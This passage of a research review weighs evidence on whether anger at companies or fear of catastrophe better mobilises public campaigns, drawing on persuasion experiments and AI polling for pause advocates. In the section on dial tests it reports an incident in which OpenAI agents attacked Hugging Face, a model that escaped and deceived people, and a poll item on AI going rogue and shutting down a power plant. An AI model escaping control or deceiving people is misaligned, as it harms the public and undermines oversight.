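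*Harnessing Anger to Persuade* (Skurka, 2024) takes a less favourable view of the evidence and lists this experiment among several that did not find the predicted interaction between anger and efficacy. Another is *Anger, Efficacy, and Message Processing* (Bessarabova, Turner and Richards, 2023), which had 140 participants. Angrier participants thought more about the message, and anger, efficacy and careful thought were all associated with stronger intentions to act. An organiser can conclude that anger and efficacy both seem to help, but not that anger fails to motivate people who doubt they can win.

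### Blaming soft drink companies

Skurka has run two experiments with messages about companies that market sugary drinks to children. The first randomly assigned 551 people to one of four messages or to a control group that saw none. The messages combined high or low anger with high or low efficacy. The angrier messages increased support for policies, mostly for those that would punish the companies. Skurka estimated how much the messages increased support by making people angry, combining their effect on anger with the link between anger and support. The estimate was 0.45 for punitive policies, with an uncertainty range of 0.32 to 0.62. For other policies it was 0.08, and the effect might have been zero.

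The angrier messages had no overall effect on whether people intended to campaign. Readers who felt angrier after reading them did have stronger intentions, as did readers who felt more confident that they could make a difference. These are only correlations, and people who anger easily may be more willing to campaign anyway. Supporters and opponents of the policies responded similarly, contrary to Turner's model.

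For the second experiment, Skurka argued that earlier researchers had offered angry people the wrong kind of encouragement. A frightening message works better if it also explains how to stay safe, because frightened people want protection. Angry people want the offender punished, so they should respond best to a message that increases their retributive efficacy, the belief that an action will punish the offender or hold it to account. Readers in an earlier test were told only that "even small activities can help", which gives an angry person no reason to think that the company will suffer.

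In January 2023, Skurka had 1,244 American adults read an online opinion article with up to two parts. The first part accused the sugary drink industry, either strongly or mildly. The strong version, headlined "The Sugary Drink Industry Is to Blame for Childhood Obesity", claimed that the companies knew about the harm and deliberately targeted children. The mild version cast doubt on both claims. The second part proposed solutions, such as banning advertisements for sugary drinks in media that children see. It told some readers that these solutions would reduce obesity and "make companies pay for their actions", and others only that they would reduce obesity. Some people received only one of the two parts, and those who received neither read about a shorebird.

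The strong accusation raised anger at the industry from 2.84 to 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 7. Dividing this difference by the usual spread between people gives an effect size of 0.32, and psychologists call anything around 0.2 small. The accusation did not make people more afraid or more hopeful, but it made them slightly sadder. Because anger is hard to produce in a laboratory, Kalny, Turner and Walter (2024) reviewed 31 persuasion experiments to see how well researchers can provoke it and what other emotions they also provoke.

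In the second experiment, making people angrier did not make them more supportive of the policies. This counts against the first experiment's result, because the second had more than twice as many participants. Proposing solutions did increase support, from 4.66 to 5.02 when the solutions would punish the companies (an effect size of 0.23) and to 4.94 when they would only reduce obesity (0.18). An effect size of 0.23 means that, if support follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about punishing the companies would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who read no solutions about 56% of the time.

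The interaction Skurka had predicted did not appear. Solutions helped whether or not an accusation came first, and presenting them as a way to punish the companies worked no better than presenting them as a way to reduce obesity. Neither the accusation nor the solution changed people's average intention to sign a petition or contact an official in the next month, which was only 2.74 out of 7. For an AI campaigner, this suggests that "a pause would give researchers time to make AI safe" and "a pause would stop companies profiting from a gamble with our lives" might both win a little support, but that neither would bring many people to a march.

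Skurka points out that the test was weak because the article that promised punishment barely increased retributive efficacy compared with the one that promised only less obesity (4.87 against 4.71). The experiment could therefore show little about the effect of a strong belief in punishment. Skurka also looked at people's own anger and beliefs. Anger was more closely linked to support for the policies among people who thought the policies would punish the companies, while its link to campaigning depended on whether people thought their actions would reduce obesity. Skurka made these comparisons only after seeing the main results, and the beliefs were not randomly assigned. If the patterns hold up, campaigners might promise accountability when they want people to back a law, and a solution to the problem when they want volunteers.

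People who read the strong accusation also became slightly more confident that the policies would punish the industry, although the accusation mentioned no policies. Skurka suspects that angry people want to believe the offender will be punished.

### Why did opponents become more willing to act?

The accusation made people who already opposed regulating soft drink companies angrier with the article's writers, as Turner predicts, by 0.56 points on the seven-point scale compared with opponents who read no accusation. Oddly, it also made them more willing to campaign, by 0.28 points, while supporters of regulation didn't change.

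They may have been both irritated and persuaded. The accusation did not make them feel that anyone was threatening their freedom to decide, which usually makes people resist a message. Skurka also cites the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who reviewed political messaging experiments and found no consistent sign that messages push opponents further away. Alternatively, people who said they disliked regulation may not have held that view very firmly.

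A less encouraging explanation is possible, because Skurka asked people how likely they were to take action on childhood obesity, not how likely they were to demand regulation. An opponent of regulation who said he was likely to act could have been planning to ask his local council for more sports fields. The result is also fragile, because it only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.041) and Skurka had not registered the prediction in advance. The experiment gives campaigners some reason not to write off every listener who is annoyed by their message, but little reason to expect the message to win opponents over.

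### What does the wider evidence show?

*Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants. Each study compared people whom researchers had made angry with people in a neutral condition. Anger had no reliable effect on attitudes (a correlation of −0.03) or intentions (0.06). It had a small effect on behaviour (0.15), but 11 of the 13 studies that measured behaviour were about negotiation. They are weak evidence that anger would lead people to join a march, because joining a march is not much like conceding more to an angry opponent in a bargaining game.

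Anger's effect on attitudes was slightly positive when the message included strong arguments (0.09) or showed that the proposed action would work (0.07), and slightly negative when researchers had made people angry about something unrelated (−0.09). The effect also became negative as anger grew more intense, although this pattern comes from only 12 studies. Bessarabova and colleagues had found no such decline, perhaps because their one experiment did not make people angry enough.

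These results complicate Tiedens and Linton's finding that angry people pay less attention to the quality of arguments than worried people do. Strong arguments persuaded better than weak ones in the experiments that made people only mildly angry, but argument strength made no detectable difference in those that made people angrier. A campaigner with a complicated case about AI might therefore do better with a mildly angry audience than with a very angry one.

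Walter and colleagues warn that most of these studies tried to change people's minds, whereas Turner's model concerns people who already agree. The neutral conditions also don't show how fear would have done. Research on American elections comes closer to comparing anger with fear. In a national sample, Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found that anger, but not fear, predicted demanding kinds of participation, such as attending a rally rather than just wearing a button. This is one of the best reasons to think that anger mobilises people better than fear. But people who are already involved in politics may get angrier during a campaign, and an election gives them an opponent to defeat on a fixed date.

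Donating is another action that costs people something. *Examining the rage donation trend* (2020) reports a national survey of 1,275 people about donating to causes out of anger. Efficacy, or feeling capable, predicted people's attitudes and behaviour better than anger did. Anger was directly linked to their attitudes and to how much they communicated about a cause, and partly predicted efficacy. Angry people may therefore give partly because anger makes them feel capable, though the survey could not show which came first.

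*Rage donations and mobilization* (Chapman, 2022) suggests that campaigners might calm their own supporters by accident. In three experiments, 934 participants read tweets from their own side of a debate about abortion or racial discrimination. The tweets sometimes increased giving indirectly, by making people feel more effective and closer to the victims, but they also sometimes decreased it indirectly, by reducing anger and the sense of injustice. Perhaps people feel less need to be angry when others are already angry for them. In the wind farm experiments, by contrast, information about what people can achieve together made participants angrier. The effect may depend on whether supporters learn what they could do or see that others are already doing it.

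### Did anger at tobacco companies stop teenagers smoking?

The best-known campaign against an industry, "truth", began in the United States in early 2000. According to the National Cancer Institute (2020), the foundation behind it was created as part of a legal settlement with the tobacco companies. Philip Morris and Lorillard had started their own campaigns against youth smoking in 1998. The Communication Initiative contrasts Philip Morris's campaign, which told teenagers to "just say no", with "truth", which exposed how the companies marketed cigarettes.

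*The theory of 'truth'* (Hersey, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2005) used telephone surveys of 16,000 teenagers from before the campaign's launch and 8 and 15 months after it. Teenagers in areas with more exposure to the campaign had more negative beliefs about the tobacco industry's practices, and a statistical analysis linked such beliefs to whether teenagers smoked. Truth Initiative, as the foundation is now called, cites a 2009 study which estimated that the campaign kept 450,000 teenagers from starting to smoke in its first four years. That figure comes from the organisation that ran the campaign, and it depends on an estimate of how many teenagers would otherwise have started. Still, the evidence covers teenagers' behaviour over several years rather than their feelings after reading one article.

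Anger probably contributed. *The Relationship Between Advertising-Induced Anger and Self-efficacy on Persuasive Outcomes* (Ilakkuvan, Turner and colleagues, 2017) examined how people aged 15 to 21 responded to two of the advertisements. Those who were both angry and confident had more thoughts in line with the message, and were more willing to talk about the campaign, than those who were neither.

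The campaign also offered teenagers an identity by presenting the refusal of cigarettes as edgy and rebellious, much as cigarette advertisements had presented smoking. In a survey of 2,306 young people, the appeal of this brand statistically explained part of the link between the campaign and not smoking. A teenager who refused a cigarette could be defying the companies, copying someone cool or both. If most of the campaign's effect came from identity, AI campaigners would learn more from its style than from its accusations.

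Giving Compass describes an experiment by Christopher Bryan and colleagues in which some teenagers read exposés of how food companies market junk food, while others read conventional material about the benefits of healthy eating. Those who read the exposés chose fewer junk snacks the next day than the others did, and more often chose water over sugary drinks. The exposés changed real behaviour, although choosing a snack is an easy way to defy a company.

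Zhou, Ramírez and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison with fear in *The Effectiveness of Empowerment Versus Fear Messaging on Sugary Beverage Consumption Intentions*. They randomly assigned 231 young Latina women to one of two videos. One covered the health risks of sugary drinks and the industry's manipulative practices. The other used fear and focused on individual behaviour. Women found the industry video more effective, and it did more to convince them that their community had some control (an effect size of 0.49 against 0.15). But the videos differed in whether they treated the problem as collective or personal, as well as in whether they used fear. The industry video also warned of the health risks, so the result supports combining an accusation with a warning more than it supports dropping the warning.

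Fear can also change personal habits. *Fear-based ads help to convince teens to cut back on sugary drinks*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes an experiment in which frightening ads increased teenagers' intention to drink less soda. Fear is supposed to work when people have an obvious way to protect themselves, as these teenagers did, but no similar change in habits would protect someone from an AI catastrophe.

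### Angry and hopeful messages in Zimbabwe

In 2015 Transform Zimbabwe, a small opposition party, ran a field experiment on its supporters. Zimbabwe's ruling party had governed since independence in 1980 and had often used violence against its opponents. Transform Zimbabwe randomly assigned its WhatsApp groups to receive either angry or enthusiastic messages, in two rounds two weeks apart. By the second round there were 85 groups with 929 members.

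The angry video in that round follows a grandmother who takes her sick granddaughter to a clinic that has no medicine. Their truck breaks down in a pothole on the way to a hospital. At the hospital, a man bribes the nurse and takes the grandmother's place in the queue. In the enthusiastic version, set in a future Zimbabwe, the nurses treat the girl and she comes home healthy.

Over the next 24 hours, groups that received the angry messages scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on an index of participation. About 30 percent more people took part, and they used the party's victory sign almost three times as often. Because the starting numbers were low, these increases amount to less than one extra participant and about one extra victory sign per group. Only the increase in victory signs was clearly significant on its own. The party also tracked donations but received fewer than 20 in total.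 Giving money to parties is unusual in Zimbabwe, so the small number of donations is weak evidence of how committed the party's supporters were.

This experiment is especially relevant to organisers because a real party measured what its members did. The members already agreed with the party, as Turner requires, but the angry messages were no more effective in groups that were also told "We have the power to transform Zimbabwe!", so there was again no interaction between anger and efficacy. The angry messages raised the share of replies that expressed anger by 3 or 4 percentage points and the share that expressed enthusiasm by 13. They may have worked by making the party's alternative seem more worth having.

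The party designed both versions to convey the same information, but the story about a bribe describes wrongdoing and the story about a good hospital does not. Learning of the wrongdoing could have mattered as much to supporters as the emotion. The experiment also can't show how a frightening message would have done, or whether people who post a victory sign will turn up at a rally.

### Who is to blame for climate change?

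The climate movement resembles the movement against AI risk more closely, because individuals can't solve either problem by refusing a product. In the wildfire experiment by Algan and colleagues, blaming a power company for neglecting its power lines changed views on climate policy. A message accusing oil companies of hiding what they knew about global warming would be a better parallel, because it would concern the cause of the danger.

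A message about climate policy may not affect readers' anger if it doesn't blame anyone. In *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, Feldman and Hart (2015) gave 425 Americans news articles about the effects of climate change. Some versions also described a government plan to cut pollution from power plants, and said that people could easily comment on it, that officials would listen or that the plan would work. These additions changed how hopeful and how afraid readers were, but not how angry, and they increased participation indirectly, through hope. Because the articles did not accuse anyone, the results are not evidence that an accusation would have failed.

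PsyPost's *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement* describes a survey in which anger, especially at what people do to the climate, was associated with climate activism and somewhat with support for climate policies. Anger did not predict whether people tried to reduce their own carbon footprint. AI campaigners need roughly this pattern, since they want people to press for a pause rather than change their habits. About a tenth of the responses instead expressed anger at climate measures or at claims that the problem is serious. People angry about AI could be similarly divided, with some angry at the companies and others at the campaigners who want to stop them.

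### How much of this applies to AI?

The campaigns against tobacco and soft drinks had visible victims. Most American teenagers could have met someone who was ill from smoking, and Transform Zimbabwe's supporters knew what a clinic without medicine was like. AI campaigners have no victims of a catastrophe to point to. They can point to people who have lost work to AI, but a company can compensate those people and keep building more powerful systems.

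AI campaigners also have less proof of deceit. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, whereas the leaders of the AI companies have acknowledged the danger of AI. Their openness helps campaigners show that the companies know about the harm, and people get angrier at an offender who knows; Skurka's strong article had to argue that the soft drink companies knew. But people also get angrier when the harm is intentional, and the AI executives do not mean to kill anyone.

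The tobacco campaign is strong evidence that accusing an industry can change personal choices, but much weaker evidence that it can bring people to a protest. A teenager who was angry with Philip Morris could refuse a cigarette, which protected his own health and deprived the company of a little revenue, and he didn't need anyone else to join in. Someone who is angry with OpenAI can cancel her ChatGPT subscription, but she remains just as exposed to whatever the company builds next. To reduce that risk, she has to help change what companies or governments do.

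The "truth" campaign was also far better funded than PauseAI, with money from the tobacco settlement, and it ran for more than 15 years. AI campaigners face opponents who can afford advertisements, such as the political funds behind Leading the Future. Anger may help campaigners counter those advertisements. Liu, King and Niederdeppe found in *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Opposition-Targeted Inoculation and Visual Strategies* that a message warning people about the opponents of limits on soft drink marketing made them angry and readier to argue back, which reduced the effect of later messages against the policy. A warning about AI companies' political spending might similarly protect support for a pause, even if it did not bring more people to protests.

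People also already knew that smoking was deadly and that sugary drinks were bad for children, so the tobacco and soft drink campaigners could go straight to what the companies had done. AI campaigners still have to persuade many people that the danger is real.

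## What do tests and polls on AI itself show about anger and fear?

No published experiment appears to compare anger at AI companies directly with fear of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have instead compared frightening articles with hopeful ones, or warnings about extinction with warnings about jobs, children and the environment. The closest study is a British trial that measured people's anger and whether they signed a real petition, but it varied the harm they read about, not the emotion they felt.

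### Does frightening people about AI change their minds?

In a study funded by Lightspeed Grants, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles about AI or to a control group. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. One described only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

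The frightening article did the most to convince readers that AI is dangerous. Among those who read it, 9 percent rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also did the most to raise support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Fear seemed to increase support for the pause and hope to reduce it.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences in support could be due to chance. Those readers found their article more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. A campaigner who wants a pause might therefore choose a frightening message, but should probably also explain how a pause could succeed.

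The frightening and hopeful articles each slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and a commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, something else about the articles might explain the results. The experiment shows that fear can win support for a pause, but not whether anger would win more, because she did not write an article to make people angry.

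Frightening people about the distant future does not seem to distract them from present harms. According to the University of Zurich, Fabrizio Gilardi and his colleagues showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but people still worried much more about present problems.

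### Which harms make people want to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

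In its simplest form, the score for a message in such a test is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

With 1,063 people each seeing 60 messages, every message appeared about 3,500 times. A message chosen as the most compelling 1,000 times and the least compelling 650 times would score 0.1. Because people had to choose, they couldn't rate everything highly. But the scores are only relative, so one of the 18 messages would come first even if none of them could persuade anyone to sign anything.

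Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. Inequality, the theme closest to a grievance against the rich and powerful, also did poorly, which gives campaigners some reason to doubt that resentment alone will win support.

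Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might be a hard subject. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they struggle to connect an unprecedented event with their own lives. The researchers inferred these reasons from other research and did not test them on AI. They also suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to think about extinction and still act.

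That suspicion matters for recruitment because a march of 300 people needs only a tiny minority of the public, and a message that most people dislike may still be the best way to reach that minority. If one American in a thousand would ever march about AI, a sample of 1,063 would include about one such person, and the average score would be almost no evidence of what moved that person. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups rose after frightening news in 2026, which is a reason not to abandon warnings based only on a test of average opinion.

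A preference for messages about jobs may not lead to protest either. In the focus groups that accompanied the test, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Activists using an injustice frame would try to give them someone to blame, by presenting job loss as a choice made by an employer or an AI company.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. Their two co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms to build public demand for regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They have no obvious reason to make existential risk look unpopular, except that doing so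 could support the strategy they recommend.

### A British trial that measured anger

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the trial that comes closest to comparing anger with fear. In March 2026, the researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The trial was randomised and preregistered. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an online essay by a technology founder, describes the results. The Lab had asked for $52,750 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for similar research that listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors.

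Environmental harms scored 100 on the Lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to score each harm relative to the most effective one, since the top score is 100. If so, the score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

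Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is the best evidence so far from research on AI itself that anger mobilises people better than fear. But the researchers did not randomly assign the emotion, so people who already opposed AI might have been both angrier and readier to sign, regardless of what they read. The result also concerns anger in general, and a participant angry about the environment may have blamed the government or other users of AI instead of the companies.

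Extinction scored badly in both message tests, but that may not mean campaigners should stop talking about it. If anger led people to act, extinction may have scored badly because the researchers presented it as a hazard, with nobody to blame. Neither account of the tests describes a version in which named executives knowingly risked the reader's life. Such a version might do better, or people might find it as remote as any other message about superintelligence.

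The ranking of harms also changes with the country and the question. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in the British trial. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a British study by a communications consultancy, concluded that safety, not jobs, was now the focus of public concern. Seismic's own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, from June 2025, found slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60 percent) than on jobs (57 percent). But relationships scored much lower than jobs in the British trial, so what worries people most is a poor guide to what they will act on.

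Even the environment, the most effective subject, can be used in AI's favour. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that presented AI's effects on the environment as good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. A company can therefore respond to anger about data centres by promising that AI will help save energy, and some people will believe it.

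### How do people react to what companies have done?

Few message tests have examined the conduct of AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes some reactions to messages on this subject. The research firm held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in one round at the end of July 2026 and another in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which lines they respond to. The summary does not give the number of participants or their scores, or name the client.

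In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a problem for campaigners such as Guido Reichstadter, whose charge of recklessness relies on those warnings, because people who think the warnings are hype won't see ignoring them as reckless.

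For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The story gave people who might have dismissed catastrophic risk as scaremongering a real event to think about, and Engagious says it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants brought up science fiction films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film.

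Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the difference in reactions. The story was also about a model that escaped and deceived people, not a company that failed to contain it. "Horrified" suggests fear at least as much as anger. The groups therefore show that a real incident can make a warning believable, but not that blaming OpenAI for it would have worked better.

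Company conduct mattered more when participants discussed remedies. The script said government had to act because frontier AI companies were not taking safety seriously, and proposed specific measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucrats. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. In the first round, people had supported such measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to persuade people about extinction to win support for oversight, although a kill switch is a much smaller demand than a pause.

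British dial tests of five policy messages give stronger support for naming a culprit. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, the strongest messages named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. These elements closely match the definition of an injustice frame, plus a remedy. But the five messages presumably differed in many other ways, and people judged how persuasive they were, not whether they would act on them.

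*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. It showed people quotations about AI without saying who had written them. 44 percent of voters agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's accusation that AI works against "the working man" and serves "a rich and powerful elite", while between 32 and 38 percent agreed with quotations in favour of AI from Sam Altman and two technology investors. More voters, 60 percent, agreed with Pope Leo XIV's appeal for the builders of AI to develop moral discernment, but this was a polite request that few people would refuse.

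Researchers have yet to vary the company's motive on its own. A useful test would describe the same release of a dangerous model to every reader, but vary whether the company wanted profit, had broken a promise, was careless or believed it was saving the world. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares articles that describe AI systems in human terms with articles that do not, and includes a "Doomsday" set about severe risks. These versions change how readers see the AI system or the danger, but not what they think of the people behind it.

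### How many people are angry?

In March 2026, Gallup released a survey of Generation Z (roughly people born between 1997 and 2012), a generation that includes many of the movement's marchers. The share who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 percent, while the share who felt excited had fallen from 36 to 22 percent, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026).

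The figure does not show whom these young people are angry with. One may resent OpenAI, another a teacher who wrongly accused her of cheating, and a third the fake pictures on his social media. Turner's study of election advertisements suggests that the target of the anger matters. From the finding that 31 percent of young people are angry about AI, campaigners cannot infer that 31 percent are angry at AI companies, or that any of them want a pause.

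Most other polls measure something else, although reporters and campaigners often call it anger.

| What the poll measures | Example | Why it is not the same as anger |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Seven in ten Britons worry about AI's economic effects | People can worry about a change that they blame on nobody |
| Distrust | 42 percent of people in Seismic's survey doubt that AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind | People can calmly expect a company to put itself first |
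| A negative view of AI | 71 percent of American voters call AI's future "concerning" or "a big threat" | The question is about a technology, not about a wrong that someone has done |

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that one in five people thought AI would create civil unrest, though expecting unrest doesn't mean wanting to take part in it. In Seismic's survey, 33 percent of people trusted developers to consider the public, so distrust was more common than trust but not overwhelming.

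Some of the anger may be stronger than polls can capture. Toscano and Stone conclude that many Americans hate AI "with a visceral passion", citing comments that people added at the end of the survey. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against her family. Dozens of comments were negative and very few were positive. But dozens is a small fraction of 6,200, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment, so the comments show that some people are furious but not how many.

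Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* also moves quickly from worry to anger. It says that "public anger is building", then that the voters who have left the Labour Party are the ones most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the political system tend towards the right-wing party Reform, it says, and those who still think someone can fix it tend towards the Greens. Even if these voters are angry, they want different things, so one angry message may not bring them all to the same protest.

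Fear is hard to track too. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60 percent of people across various polls have been concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear change over time. The essay on the British trial, also citing Seismic, reports that this concern fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Differences in question wording could easily produce such a gap, so neither figure is good evidence of whether warnings about catastrophe are working.

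### Do people want to punish AI companies?

People want companies to pay for harm, which is a clearer sign of blame. Toscano and Stone asked respondents whether they would support "major financial fines or penalties" for an AI company in five situations.

| What the AI system does | American voters who support major fines or penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
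| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect help with studying | 43% |

The power plant scenario is the most relevant to campaigners against catastrophic risk. Bigman's studies of hiring suggested that a machine can shield its makers from blame. This poll suggests that the shield is only partial, because more than two-thirds of voters would penalise a company even when its system had "gone rogue". Perhaps even more would have done so if an employee had shut down the plant, but the poll didn't include that case.

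In all of these situations, the harm has already happened. PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training dangerous models before they hurt anyone. A voter who would fine a company after a blackout might still let it take the risk of causing one. Asking whether to penalise a company for knowingly building a system it could not control would better test the movement's accusation.

About 80 percent of people also wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, with strong support from voters of both parties. The Institute for Family Studies had itself campaigned against attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI, but Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible. Few people would object to liability for harming children in any industry, so the figure may reflect concern for children as much as views on AI.

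Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment to test whether these views might affect elections. They randomly told people that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one position on AI, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates who wanted to make companies liable for harming children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. The researchers advise treating such self-reports with caution. Still, mild anger is more likely to change someone's vote than to lead them to march, since most of these people will vote anyway.

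### Why do majorities not fill the streets?

According to the essay on the British trial, 89 percent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. That would be around 49 million of Britain's roughly 55 million adults. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026, or one for every 160,000 who want such a regulator. The comparison is a little unfair because the march was not about a regulator and London is hard to reach from places as far away as Glasgow. But even if ten times as many people had come, an organiser could not have predicted the turnout from the poll.

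Part of the reason is that people can support a policy without caring much about it. In Seismic's survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when people named important problems without prompting. Someone who wants an AI regulator may prefer to spend her one free Saturday with her children or on a cause she ranks higher.

In a large experiment, far fewer people signed a petition about AI than said they would, even though signing takes only a few minutes. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, supported by grants from the Italian province of Bolzano. Participants were offered a choice of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43 percent said they intended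 to sign one. At the end of the survey they received a link to the petition they had chosen, but only about 3 percent of the sample signed.

About one in fourteen of those who said they would sign therefore did so. This is a larger drop than one might expect from the weaker correlations with behaviour in research on other causes. At that rate, a new message that persuaded another 30 people in 1,000 to say they would sign would produce about 2 more signatures. The study's design probably caused some of the drop, because the polling company would not allow the link to appear straight after the question. But organisers face the same problem, because people who mean to join a march have days or weeks to forget it.

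Before the petitions, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI from a politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but did not make people detectably more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced that willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5.

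The pessimistic statement did not accuse a company or warn of extinction, so this is not evidence that an angry message would fail. It also promised that a politician would deal with the problem, which may have given readers less reason to act themselves. A couple of months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again and found no lasting effect of the statements on their policy views. About half said they had been or would become politically active on the subject, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

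The petitions people signed offer a little evidence that the angriest demand does not always attract the most supporters. The balanced petition received 52 percent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 percent and the optimistic one 12 percent. In the follow-up survey, people associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear. But signers may have chosen it because they agreed with it more or thought it would be more popular.

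More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a petition, compared with 3 percent in this one. The British trial took place more than a year later, after much more news about AI, and its participants had spent time reading about a particular harm. Differences in procedure may also matter, because people are much less likely to sign if they have to open another website and add their names in public. The two signing rates differ so much that it would be unwise to use either to predict attendance at a march.

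Local campaigns against data centres have turned opposition into action more successfully. The essay on the British trial counts more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, and describes a small town in Pennsylvania where over 1,800 people signed a petition and stopped a project. It contrasts this with the 300 people who marched in London, but getting people to sign a petition is much easier than getting them to march. The better explanation for the local groups' success is that their opponents are nearby and the decision is specific. A resident knows which company wants to build, which councillors will vote and what will happen to her electricity bill. None of this shows whether she is angrier than someone in London who fears superintelligence, or just more likely to win.

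Researchers have a practical reason for measuring intentions instead of attendance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two messages at the usual level of significance, an experiment needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who turn up after each message. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would march after a frightening message and 2 in 1,000 after an angry one. Even though anger doubles attendance, the experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group, all of whom lived close enough to come.

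Campaigners could run a much smaller test on their own supporters, who are more likely to march. If 2 percent of a mailing list came after a frightening invitation and 3 percent after an angry one, fewer than 8,000 names would be enough to detect the difference. The two invitations should offer the same march and the same hope of success, and differ only in whether they describe a danger or accuse a company of creating it. An invitation that mixed anger with other motives, as one strategy in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does by combining moral outrage with empathy, would not show the effect of anger alone. PauseAI could send each invitation to a random half of its list and count who came, much as Transform Zimbabwe did with its WhatsApp groups.

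## Would an angry mass movement help or harm the case for a pause?

Most people who are angry about AI seem to be angry about jobs, children, data centres or billionaires, and few are thinking about extinction. The pause groups could recruit far more people if they campaigned on these more common concerns, but they would then share a movement with people who may not want a pause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for joining them ("normies" is insiders' slang for ordinary people). It cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

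### The case for joining other causes

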